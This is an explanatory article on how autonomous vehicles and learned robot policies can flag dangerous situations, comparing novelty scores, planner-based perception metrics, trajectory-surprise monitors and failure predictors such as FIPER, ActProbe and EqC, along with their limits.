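Companies can find more examples by searching all their recorded driving, whether or not anyone took over. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu and colleagues wrote rules for finding ten kinds of difficult situation, including a cyclist losing control nearby, another vehicle cutting in aggressively, and debris in the car's path that could damage the car. Waymo's software had already marked the objects and movements in each recording, so a program could apply most of the rules automatically. The researchers also used Google's AI model Gemini to search for particular rare objects.

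The automatic search kept 6,888 miles from a recent set of 6,391,012, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected around 70% of what it found, leaving about 0.03% of the total. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

Reviewers marked the earliest moment when the critical event was visible. A model then generated up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds. Software cut these to a dozen or fewer, and human raters chose three and scored each from 0 to 10. A path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The raters had to include at least one path they considered appropriate.

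These scores have an advantage over most other labels because they describe what happens if the car responds in a particular way. They also penalize excessive caution, such as braking hard for a harmless object, which a system that overreacts to novelty needs to learn to avoid.

The size of the penalties is harder to defend. Under the basic rules, a path loses only twice as many points for a collision as for needless braking. Raters could take off more points when a path had several faults, but the scores don't measure how much harm would follow. The raters also judged each path against what other road users did in the recording, so they had to guess how those people would have reacted to a different path. And if a dangerous situation matches none of the search rules and nobody chose it by hand, it stays among the other 6.4 million miles.

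### Creating dangerous cases

Even a large fleet may not record enough harm to learn from, a problem Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". Ordinary methods for training on unbalanced data usually work when the common class outnumbers the rare one by less than 1,000 to 1, but Liu and Feng say the ratio often exceeds 1,000,000 to 1 in safety-critical driving tasks.

Their mathematical argument concerns how neural networks learn. Training adjusts the network in small steps, and each step is an average of the adjustments computed from many examples. If ordinary driving contributes nothing useful on average, it still adds random variation, which can hide the contribution of the few critical examples. Let *ρ* be the share of examples that are critical. Under Liu and Feng's assumptions,

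variance using all examples ≥ (1/*ρ*) × variance using only the critical ones

If one example in a million is critical, leaving out the ordinary ones reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million. This assumes, among other things, that critical and ordinary examples produce adjustments of about the same average size, which is most plausible early in training.

In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng argue that the critical set should include not only crashes but also near misses in which the car avoided a crash. Without these near misses, the network would have no examples of what worked.

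Simulation can produce dangerous situations on demand. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, first built simulated motorway traffic that copied how often real drivers change lanes, brake and accelerate. They then made certain vehicles behave dangerously at selected moments, such as by cutting in front of the car under test, and left the rest of the traffic unchanged.

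This produces far too many crashes, so the researchers have to correct the count with a method called importance sampling. They give each simulated event a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the simulation

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of every 10,000 real encounters, and the simulator makes it happen in 1 of every 10. Each simulated cut-in then has a weight of 0.001. If 10,000 simulated encounters include 1,000 cut-ins and 50 of those end in a crash, the raw crash rate is 1 in 200. After weighting, the 50 crashes count as 0.05 of a crash in 10,000 encounters, or 1 in 200,000. If the simulator had used the real cut-in rate, the 10,000 encounters would have included about one cut-in and probably no crash.

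The weights become unreliable if the simulator changes too many things at once, because a few events with huge weights can dominate the result. Feng and colleagues therefore changed only a few vehicles' behaviour at critical moments. They justify this with US figures for 2018, when crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal crash injuries.

The same group later trained the simulated drivers only on safety-critical moments. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), this can reduce the miles needed for testing by 99.99%. The researchers ran real self-driving cars on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded them with virtual traffic. The study was about testing cars, but the same events can serve as training examples.

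A model trained on such examples needs a similar correction. If half of its training examples are dangerous, it will greatly overestimate how common danger is. The correction uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

true odds = model's odds × (odds of harm on the road ÷ odds of harm in the training data)

Suppose one in 100,000 situations on the road is harmful, and the model gives a scene a 99% chance of harm. After correcting for how rare harm is, the chance is only about 1 in 1,000. The correction doesn't change the order of the scenes, but it greatly changes where engineers should set the alarm threshold. It assumes that the simulated dangers look like the real ones.

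Reweighting is only as accurate as the model of real traffic behind it. Feng and colleagues built their model from recordings of motorway driving in daylight on dry roads. Their simulated drivers can cut in or brake suddenly, but the simulation doesn't include a mattress falling off a van. It will therefore record no harm from fallen mattresses however many times it runs, and reweighting can't correct this because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

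Real crash reports cover a wider range of causes. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) notes that the standard public driving datasets mostly contain safe driving, and that it is unclear whether simulations built from crash reports are realistic. The researchers instead gave an AI safety monitor the written reports, along with records of ordinary driving. For each new scene, the monitor looked up the most similar past case. Adding the crash reports made it less likely to be overcautious, perhaps because it could compare an unusual scene with cases that had ended badly.

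## Why novelty scores rank situations badly

The shortage of harmful examples doesn't prevent engineers from computing a novelty score, because they need only data from ordinary driving, not crashes, takeovers or human raters. But the score doesn't account for harm, so it ranks situations only by how unfamiliar they are.

### How three common scores work

Most novelty scores reuse a neural network built for another task, such as naming the object in a picture. The network first turns the picture into a long list of numbers called *features*, which might reflect fur or wheels. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, called a *logit*, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Treating a low top probability as a sign of novelty would miss many unusual pictures, because networks often assign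 a very high probability to one class even when a picture is unlike anything in their training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance in the features instead:

1. They ran the training pictures through the network and recorded the features just before the last layer.
2. They averaged the features of each class to find its centre, *μ*.
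3. They calculated how much the features vary around these centres and which ones vary together. The result is a table of numbers called the covariance matrix, Σ.
4. For a new picture with features *f*, they calculated the distance to each class's centre and kept the smallest.

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, here in its squared form:

novelty = smallest value, over all classes, of (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

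The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to features that normally vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A picture 10 units from the centre on the first feature scores (10/10)² = 1, while a picture 5 units from the centre on the second scores (5/1)² = 25.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, the distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the top probability. Two refinements, one of which combined features from several layers, raised the distance's detection rate to 96.4%.

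The *energy score* uses the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it in its simplest form as

energy = −log(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + … )

Familiar pictures tend to produce large logits and therefore low energy. Softmax loses the overall size of the logits because it depends only on the differences between them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a familiar picture and a picture of a house number had nearly the same top probability (1.0 and 0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar pictures, using energy instead of the top probability cut the share that passed as familiar from 51% to 33%.

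Researchers still build on the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get larger logits than others whatever the picture shows, so a picture's energy depends partly on its class. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

The third score uses two extra networks. Engineers give the first one random settings and never train it, so its outputs are meaningless but always the same for the same input. They then train the second to reproduce those outputs on familiar data. The score is the second network's error:

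novelty = distance between the second network's output and the random network's output

The error is small on inputs like those the second network was trained on and usually larger on other inputs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a version that flags unfamiliar situations for a robot.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced this score for nearly the opposite purpose, to make game-playing agents seek out the unfamiliar. The agent received a bonus reward equal to the prediction error. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents had struggled to find any reward, the agent beat the average human player without having seen a demonstration.

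Later researchers also used the bonus as a warning. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses the error to decide when an expert should take control from the agent. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) uses a version of the score either to draw agents towards unfamiliar states or to keep them away. The score doesn't determine whether novelty counts as good or bad, so the designer has to choose.

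### The missing half of the formula

Bayes' theorem shows what a novelty score lacks. For any kind of situation *x*,

chance of harm in *x* = base rate × (how common *x* is among harmful situations ÷ how common *x* is among all situations)

At best, a novelty score estimates the last term, how common *x* is overall. It would rank situations correctly if every kind of situation were equally common among the harmful ones, but on the road they are far from equally common. Turns across traffic are common both overall and among crashes, while men in bear costumes are rare overall and presumably even rarer among crashes.

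*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the order of novelty scores can mean little. The researchers tested detectors built on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of unfamiliar picture. The detectors separated most of these from familiar pictures, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel than adversarial pictures, which are ordinary pictures with small changes designed to make a network fail. An engineer worried about sabotage would want the reverse order. All the detectors produced much the same order, so averaging their scores probably wouldn't fix the ranking.

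Details that don't matter for the task can also affect a score. Hodge and colleagues repeat an example of a robot that learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its network often becomes very uncertain, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding obstacles.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Better detectors would not solve the problem. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues showed this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) by simulating a perfect detector. They argued that a monitor should reject the network's wrong answers, and that novelty is only a stand-in for wrongness. They built 27 test sets by combining each of three collections of familiar pictures with nine kinds of unfamiliar ones: three with unknown classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial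 changes. They ran two networks on each set. Because they knew which pictures were unfamiliar, they could work out which ones a perfect detector would reject.

When the test included unknown classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, all of them on familiar pictures, which it accepts by definition. On the altered and adversarial pictures, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

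The 7% depends on the share of pictures that are unfamiliar, which would probably be far smaller in real use than in these tests. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 pictures, of which 100 belong to unknown classes, and gets 93.7% of the familiar ones right. It makes about 624 errors on the familiar pictures and 100 on the unknown ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch the 100 errors on unknown pictures but miss the other 624, which are 86% of the total.

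Guérin and colleagues also question whether "out-of-distribution" has a clear boundary. They brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps and recorded the network's accuracy. The last two columns show what a perfect detector would do with 100 pictures at each brightness level.

| Brightness | Accuracy | If the level counts as unfamiliar | If the level counts as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% | Rejects 94 correct answers | Accepts 6 errors |
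| 2 times | 80.4% | Rejects 80 correct answers | Accepts 20 errors |
| 3 times | 55.2% | Rejects 55 correct answers | Accepts 45 errors |
| 4 times | 37.9% | Rejects 38 correct answers | Accepts 62 errors |

Nobody can say at which row the pictures become out-of-distribution. If the cutoff is the second row, the detector rejects four correct answers for every error it stops. Guérin and colleagues suggest one unambiguous definition, which counts a set of pictures as out-of-distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But this definition applies to a whole set, so it doesn't determine whether a car should rely on a single picture.

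The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score. One called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall within the range of the training examples, caught the largest share of errors. It did not stand out in the same way when the researchers judged the monitors on detecting unfamiliar pictures.

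Leaving out the training pictures that the network had got wrong improved a simple version of this monitor. One network got only 127 of 50,000 wrong, but these had widened the range that the monitor accepted. Without them, the monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its rejections were still justified. The change makes no sense for a pure novelty detector, because a training picture is familiar whether or not the network got it right.

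### Do the scores even measure novelty?

Guérin and colleagues gave the detector perfect information about which inputs were unfamiliar. Real scores lack that information, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ones cannot provide it, because they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. Distance scores measure whether the network's features are unusual, and scores based on logits measure whether the network's choice of class is uncertain.

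A clear example is a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of new pictures of these correctly. Researchers then showed it dogs and used the Mahalanobis distance as the novelty score. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, was 0.537. Guessing gives 0.5. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two were almost the same.

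Novelty scores based on logits can flag familiar pictures and miss unfamiliar ones. A photograph that contains several objects lowers a network's confidence in any one label, even if the training data were full of such photographs. Unfamiliar objects can also produce confident answers. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a threshold on the logit-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

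Li and colleagues examine the usual remedies and find that each has a flaw:

- Larger networks trained on more data learn more features and do better. But even the largest one they tested had features so similar for some familiar and unfamiliar pictures that over 5% of the error was unavoidable on a hard test.
- Engineers can train several networks and treat disagreement between them as novelty. However, the networks agree more as they get more training data, including on inputs they should doubt.
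- An extra class for "anything else" works only for things that resemble its examples. When the researchers used cups and skyscrapers as examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to one of its ordinary classes, porcupines.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of odd pictures improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures.

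Modelling the training data directly and flagging whatever is improbable can fail even when the model is perfect. Li and colleagues show why with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score because they are equally far from 0. But if the two kinds are equally common, −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar, while 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar. The perfect model has an AUROC of about 0.86. A crude rule that treats larger numbers as more novel gets 0.92, because unfamiliar values tend to be larger. Ranking situations by danger likewise requires some knowledge of which kinds of situation cause harm.

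Later work supports parts of this argument and complicates others. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls its findings complementary, but it traces one very poor result to a faulty test. A class from the training data had ended up among the "unfamiliar" pictures, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some failures that researchers blame on detectors may therefore come from the tests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on 56 networks with the same design but different training. As the networks became more accurate, detection first improved and then got worse. A company that makes its car's vision more accurate could therefore weaken the car's novelty detection without noticing.

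*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also qualifies Li and colleagues' objection to training on odd pictures. It proves that training the energy score this way ideally produces the equivalent of a classifier that separates the training data from those particular odd pictures. This training does address the right question, but only for oddities like the examples. Engineers could get a danger classifier by using dangerous scenes as the examples, but they would again need a supply of such scenes.

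### Novelty as a backstop

The best argument for novelty detection is that, unlike methods that depend on past harm, it can catch dangers nobody has listed. A model trained on simulated crashes may give a fallen mattress a low danger score if the simulator never included one. A novelty score might still flag the mattress because it is unlike anything on the roads in the training data.

This protection has gaps, as the dogs that looked like cats show. It also covers only what the sensors detect. Ice can change how the car moves without changing the camera's picture, so a score based on pictures would stay low. A danger can also become familiar. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) note in *AnoVox* that many tests use anomalies such as dogs in the street, which often appear unlabelled in the training data, so a detector may treat them as normal. The more mattresses a fleet records, the lower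 a mattress's novelty score will be after retraining, even though hitting one is as dangerous as before.

Safety engineers use novelty differently, to mark the limits of what they have tested. They write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. The original safety case doesn't cover those conditions. Conditions can also change slowly, as when crops grow around a farm robot. In both cases, engineers can respond to a rise in novelty by collecting more data, retraining the system and revising the safety case.

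*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a novelty score can protect a car's vision system outside its training area. The researchers used three networks that label every pixel in a street scene as road, person, car and so on. All three were trained on Cityscapes, a collection recorded mainly in German cities. The researchers rejected pixels whose novelty score, the Mahalanobis distance, was too large, and made the threshold stricter until the error on the remaining pixels fell to 15%. They aimed to keep at least half of the pixels.

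| Test pictures | PSPNet | DeepLab (MobileNet) | DeepLab (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 99.2% kept | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

The method worked in conditions close to those in training, but on the American pictures it had to reject over 99% of the pixels to reach the target error. In several cases, a stricter threshold even increased PSPNet's error, because the method rejected correct pixels and kept wrong ones. These were best-case results, since the researchers fitted the range of thresholds to each picture, which a moving car couldn't do. Differences in cameras and labelling rules may explain part of the drop, since A2D2 was also recorded in Germany.

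So the backstop was weakest in the unfamiliar places where it would matter most. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that a whole collection of pictures can count as out-of-distribution, but that individual pictures are still hard to judge. They reached that conclusion using the correct labels, which a car on the road doesn't have. Still, an average over thousands of pictures is much steadier than a score for one, so novelty is probably more useful for deciding whether a car should operate in a new city than whether it should brake for a particular object.

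Sorting novelty into kinds can also help engineers plan tests and responses. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, recommend testing monitors separately on each kind of unfamiliar input a system is likely to encounter, because a monitor that catches errors in fog may miss those caused by an unknown animal. Remedies also differ, since a backup sensor may help when a camera fails but won't help a network name an object it has no class for.

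A novelty score can also help check a model that predicts danger or failure. That model's low score for a mattress on the road means little if its training examples included nothing similar. A high novelty score would be a reason to distrust the low score and slow down or ask for help. The novelty score should rely on different features from the model it checks, because if both use features that don't distinguish a mattress from bare road, both scores will be low.

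## Predicting failure at the task instead of strangeness

A novelty score doesn't account for what the system is doing. A *failure predictor* is a model that estimates whether the system will fail at its task, however unusual the input looks. It should give a low score to a man in a bear costume on the pavement if the car is going to drive past him correctly, and a high score to a misjudged turn across traffic even if nothing in the scene is unusual.

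### Errors that change the plan

Self-driving software often works in stages. Perception software locates the objects around the car, prediction software estimates where they will move, and a planner chooses the car's path. A mistake in perception or prediction does harm only if it leads to a worse path.

Suppose a car is driving slowly along a street, and its planner will pass a stationary object if it calculates a gap of at least 0.3 metres. The perception software puts two objects in the wrong place:

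| Object | Position error | True gap | Calculated gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry in a car park | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m | The path stays the same and the car passes safely. |
| Skip at the kerb | 0.5 m | None (the skip is 0.1 m inside the car's path) | 0.4 m | The car carries on and hits the skip. |

The error for the lorry is 20 times as large as the error for the skip, but correcting it would change nothing. If the smaller error had been corrected, the planner would have steered around the skip.

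Standard tests of perception software don't make this distinction. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that they penalise a missed parked car far in the distance as much as a missed car braking just ahead. Their alternative has four steps:

1. They trained a planner on over 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. From a map and the objects around the car in the last two seconds, it produces a heat map of where the car is likely to be over the next four seconds or so.
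2. They ran the planner on the true objects, which human labellers had marked.
3. They ran it again on the objects that the perception software had found.
4. They measured how far the two heat maps differed.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* is the heat map from the true objects and *Q* the one from the detected objects, then for each future moment

KL divergence = sum over all positions of *P* × log(*P* / *Q*)

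The final score, called PKL, adds these up over the next few seconds. It is zero when the perception software makes no mistakes.

Philion and colleagues used PKL to score a leading detector of the time on street scenes from Boston and Singapore. In the worst-scoring scene, the detector reported a nonexistent vehicle directly ahead, and the planner predicted that the car would stop. In the best-scoring scene, it reported several people who weren't there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and had no reason to move. The researchers also showed people pairs of flawed detections that PKL and the dataset's standard score ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people chose the one PKL ranked as worse, although some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task.

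In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every entry in a public detection contest. PKL correlated only somewhat with the standard precision measure and responded differently to dense traffic, higher speeds, bends and junctions.

However, two errors can change a plan equally and differ greatly in the harm they cause. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) notes that PKL implicitly assumes that larger changes of plan mean greater harm. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a planner can only stop or continue. A missed pedestrian changes its chance of stopping from 95% to 5%, and a phantom obstacle changes it from 5% to 95%. The KL divergence is 2.65 in both cases, though the first error could kill someone and the second causes a needless stop. The paper proposes using the planner's utility instead, which is the number it uses to rank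 possible actions. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a loss of 1,000, missing the pedestrian is scored as the far worse error.

### Weighting objects by relevance

A simpler approach is to decide in advance what makes an error serious. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, did this for software that labels every pixel in a street scene. The usual score for a class such as "person" divides the correctly labelled pixels by the correct and wrong ones together. They multiplied the wrong pixels by a relevance weight, *w*:

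weighted score = correct pixels / (correct pixels + *w* × wrong pixels)

In one illustration, the software gets 47% of the area right. With a weight of 1, the score is 0.47. For a person close to the car, the weight rises to 1.5 and the score falls to 0.37. The same mistake on distant vegetation would lower the score less.

The weight combines several criteria. Time to collision and the typical cost of an accident with that type of object relate to consequence. Others, such as the software's uncertainty and whether the object is in an unusual place, are closer to novelty. Cars in the training pictures mostly appeared to the left and right, so a car directly ahead counts as unusually placed. Unusual placement is a good reason for attention in this case, but it would also give a high weight to a person on a balcony.

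Hand-set weights and planner-based scores miss different safety problems. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compares PKL with a model that weights each object by its distance, time to collision and whether its path crosses the car's. The paper concludes that both indicate safety but give different perspectives, so engineers should use them together. PKL also depends on a sound planner. If the planner would drive into a skip even when the detector reports it, failing to detect the skip doesn't change the plan, so PKL stays at zero.

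### Detecting harmful surprises during a drive

Both kinds of score require correct labels, so they are suited to testing software before release. A car on the road has no labels, but it can compare what it predicted with what then happened. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that makes this comparison.

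The prediction software generates many possible futures for each nearby road user. The planner gives each future a score, which is higher for worse outcomes, such as a short time to collision. The monitor then scores what is actually happening and raises an alarm if that score is higher than nearly all the predicted ones.

Suppose the software expects a car in the next lane to go straight on. If that car turns into the self-driving car's lane, the cost rises and the alarm goes off. If it turns the other way, the prediction was just as wrong, but the cost falls and there is no alarm. A monitor based on how improbable the movement was would treat the two turns alike.

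Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving based on real recordings. They labelled by eye which wrong predictions mattered, and found such predictions in only 3.5% of the stretches. The last column below is calculated from that share and the two error rates.

| Alarm based on | Harmless stretches flagged | Harmful errors missed | Alarms that were correct |
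|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpectedly high cost | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Short time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% | 15% |
| Possible collision if others drive as badly as they can | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Improbable movement | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

This is some of the clearest evidence for judging surprises by their effect. The alarm for improbable movement was the worst of the four on both kinds of error. On recordings of human drivers who had no collisions, it went off in 58.5% of stretches, compared with 5.4% to 6.4% for the cost-based alarm. The figures in the table make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Farid and colleagues chose each method's best threshold using the test data.

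They also derived limits on the error rates that need no driving data. Suppose a surprise means a cost in the top 5% of what the software predicted. If the monitor samples 59 futures and raises an alarm only when the actual cost exceeds all of them, the chance of flagging something that isn't a surprise is at most

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

But the limits on false alarms and misses always add up to 100%, so in this case up to 95.2% of surprises could go undetected. Farid and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in their proof, not in the monitor, which did well on both in practice. The limits also don't account for which surprises people would consider harmful. A version designed to miss less than 5% of surprises missed 13.9% of the labelled errors, because the labeller had counted some that were outside the top 5%.

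The monitor has two important gaps. It raises no alarm when the prediction software correctly forecasts a danger, because nothing unexpected happens. The planner has to handle that danger itself. The monitor also calculates the actual cost from what the car perceives, so if the perception software doesn't detect a mattress on the road, the mattress adds nothing to the cost until the car hits it.

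### Robots that run learned policies

In robotics, a *policy* is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Many current policies learn from human demonstrations. They generate a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carry out the first part and then generate another. Researchers can usually tell whether a run failed, for example by checking whether the robot stacked a set of blocks. A false alarm here is an alarm during a run that would have succeeded.

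*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes FIPER, which combines two warning signs. One is the random-network novelty score, applied to the features that the policy extracts from camera images. The other is the policy's uncertainty about which action to take. The policy is partly random, so FIPER generates 30 to 256 action chunks for the same image and compares them. Different chunks don't always mean uncertainty, since a robot choosing between two blocks may generate two quite different movements that would both work. FIPER therefore measures entropy, which is low when the movements form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered.

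FIPER adds up each score over a recent stretch of the run and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. This is because policies can cope with some unfamiliar scenes, and even successful runs include moments of uncertainty.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) predicts failure from the movements the policy generates, without using camera images. It measures how much each new action chunk differs from the previous one where they overlap in time, and how large the commanded movements are. A robot that keeps revising its plan or making oversized corrections is often about to fail. A small neural network takes these two measurements, the time elapsed and a description of the task, and estimates the chance of failure. The network learns from both successful and failed runs, so the robot has to fail some runs before the network can be trained.

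**EqC.** Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, built the warning into the way the policy chooses its movements. An EqC policy starts with a random action chunk and improves it in small steps, each of which increases a learned quantity called energy. (This is unrelated to the energy score for novelty.) Training on expert demonstrations fixes how much energy the policy should still have to gain at each point between the random start and a good movement. The warning score measures how far the actual steps depart from this:

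score = average over the steps of | energy still to gain / (distance from start to finish)² − expected value |

The score stays near zero when the steps follow the pattern from the demonstrations. An alarm requires several high scores in a row.

Zhang and colleagues label each run only by whether the robot completed the task. If someone moves the camera and the robot still succeeds, any alarm counts as a mistake. If a block slips from the robot's grip in an ordinary scene and the task fails, the detector should have raised an alarm. The researchers use these labels to set the alarm threshold and test the detector, but not to train its score. Flagging a strange scene therefore improves a detector's results only if the robot fails at the task.

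| | FIPER | ActProbe | EqC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 50 successful runs per simulated task, 10 per real task | Up to 50 runs per task, including failures | Expert demonstrations, plus 1,203 labelled runs to set the threshold |
| Threshold | A level that 90% to 99% of successful runs stay below at the same point in the run | A level meant to flag at most 15% of successful runs | The level that catches the most failures with about 10% false alarms |
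| Failures caught | 92% | Given as curves over many thresholds | 77.9% |
| Successful runs flagged | 35% | Given as curves over many thresholds | 8.5% |
| Timing | Average alarm 30% of the way through the maximum run time | AUROC of 0.758 using only the first quarter of the run | 45.5% of the maximum run time left at the alarm |

FIPER gives earlier warnings and catches more failures but interrupts many more successful runs, which is a familiar trade-off. If 5% of runs failed, about one in eight of FIPER's alarms and one in three of EqC's would come before a failure. The robots and tasks differed, so the columns don't show which system is best.

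### How much the extra signals help

The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table, and changed the size or starting position of objects to make the policies fail more often. One detector based only on how unfamiliar the images were caught 99% of failures but flagged 76% of successful runs. Used alone, FIPER's novelty score flagged 55% of successful runs and its uncertainty score flagged 44%. Raising an alarm only when both scores were high reduced this to 35% while still catching 92% of failures. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm when either score was high flagged 95% of successful runs.

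The averages combine very different results across tasks. FIPER caught every failure of the chair-pushing robot and flagged only 7% of its successes. For a robot pushing a T-shaped block into place, it caught 98% of failures but flagged 56% of successes. The researchers also used results on these same tasks to choose the type of threshold and the length of the recent stretch, both for FIPER and for the methods it was compared with, so performance on a new task could be worse.

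Some failures can't be predicted at the start. In the pretzel task, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope along its length, which changed how it bent. The first camera images looked normal, and the problem appeared only when the rope sprang back after the robot laid down one end.

ActProbe did best on tasks absent from its training data, where its AUROC for the first quarter of a run was 9 percentage points above that of the strongest overall rival. Huang and colleagues think detectors based on a policy's internal features learn too much about how particular scenes look. Movements may carry over to new scenes better than images do. However, a robot can move smoothly and confidently while doing the wrong thing, which would be hard to detect from movements alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore combines a check for inconsistent movements with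 a check on whether the task is progressing.

Part of EqC's improvement came from its new policy rather than its new warning score. An existing detector caught 61.3% of failures with a standard policy and 72.8% with an EqC policy, and EqC's own score raised this to 77.9%. The test used about 10,800 simulated runs that were not used to set the threshold. Many had altered lighting, camera angles or backgrounds, so they included plenty of unfamiliar scenes in which the robot succeeded.

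EqC's alarms also helped choose what the robot should learn next. When an alarm went off, a human expert took over and finished the task, and the researchers added the recording to the training data. Training on 30 of these recordings raised a robot's success rate at stacking blocks from 0% to an average of 96.7%. With the same starting policy and amount of data, the success rate reached only 58.3% when a skilled operator chose the moments to step in. In a smaller experiment, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra replaced the human expert. Training on six of its recordings raised a garment-folding robot's success rate from 30% to 100% over 20 trials.

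### Task failure is not the same as harm

All these methods require a definition of the task. According to the FIPER paper, its method needs a clear definition of failure, which is easy to give for stacking blocks but harder for a walking robot that has to keep to a certain speed. Failure is harder still to define for driving. The cost in Farid and colleagues' test combined seven terms, including time to collision, passenger comfort, the speed limit and distance from the destination, so a high cost doesn't always mean danger. Which errors matter also depends on the task. Philion and colleagues note that people on the pavement may not matter to a car waiting at a light, but a taxi has to detect them to find its passengers.

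A wrong task description can make ActProbe's predictions worse than guessing. When Huang and colleagues gave it descriptions of unrelated tasks, its AUROC on tasks that involved a coffee machine fell from 0.823 to 0.400.

Even a perfect failure predictor would not rank situations by harm, because

expected harm = chance of failure × average harm when the task fails + chance of success × average harm when it succeeds

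and a failure predictor estimates only the chance of failure. Suppose one robot has a 30% chance of failing to fold a towel, and another has a 2% chance of dropping a pan of boiling water near a child. A failure predictor ranks the towel first. FIPER's researchers make a similar point about warehouses, where a misplaced object is often harmless but a person has to check every alarm. They contrast this with surgical assistance, where an early warning may justify more false alarms.

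A robot can also succeed at its task and still do harm. If success means only that the chair ends up under the table, a run in which the robot hits somebody's leg counts as a success. FIPER could use that run as an example of normal behaviour when setting its thresholds, and EqC would count an alarm during it as a mistake. Researchers can include some harms in the definition of success. For example, EqC's sweeping robot succeeds only if it empties the dustpan without spilling anything. But they have to think of each harm in advance, and a rare one is easy to leave out.

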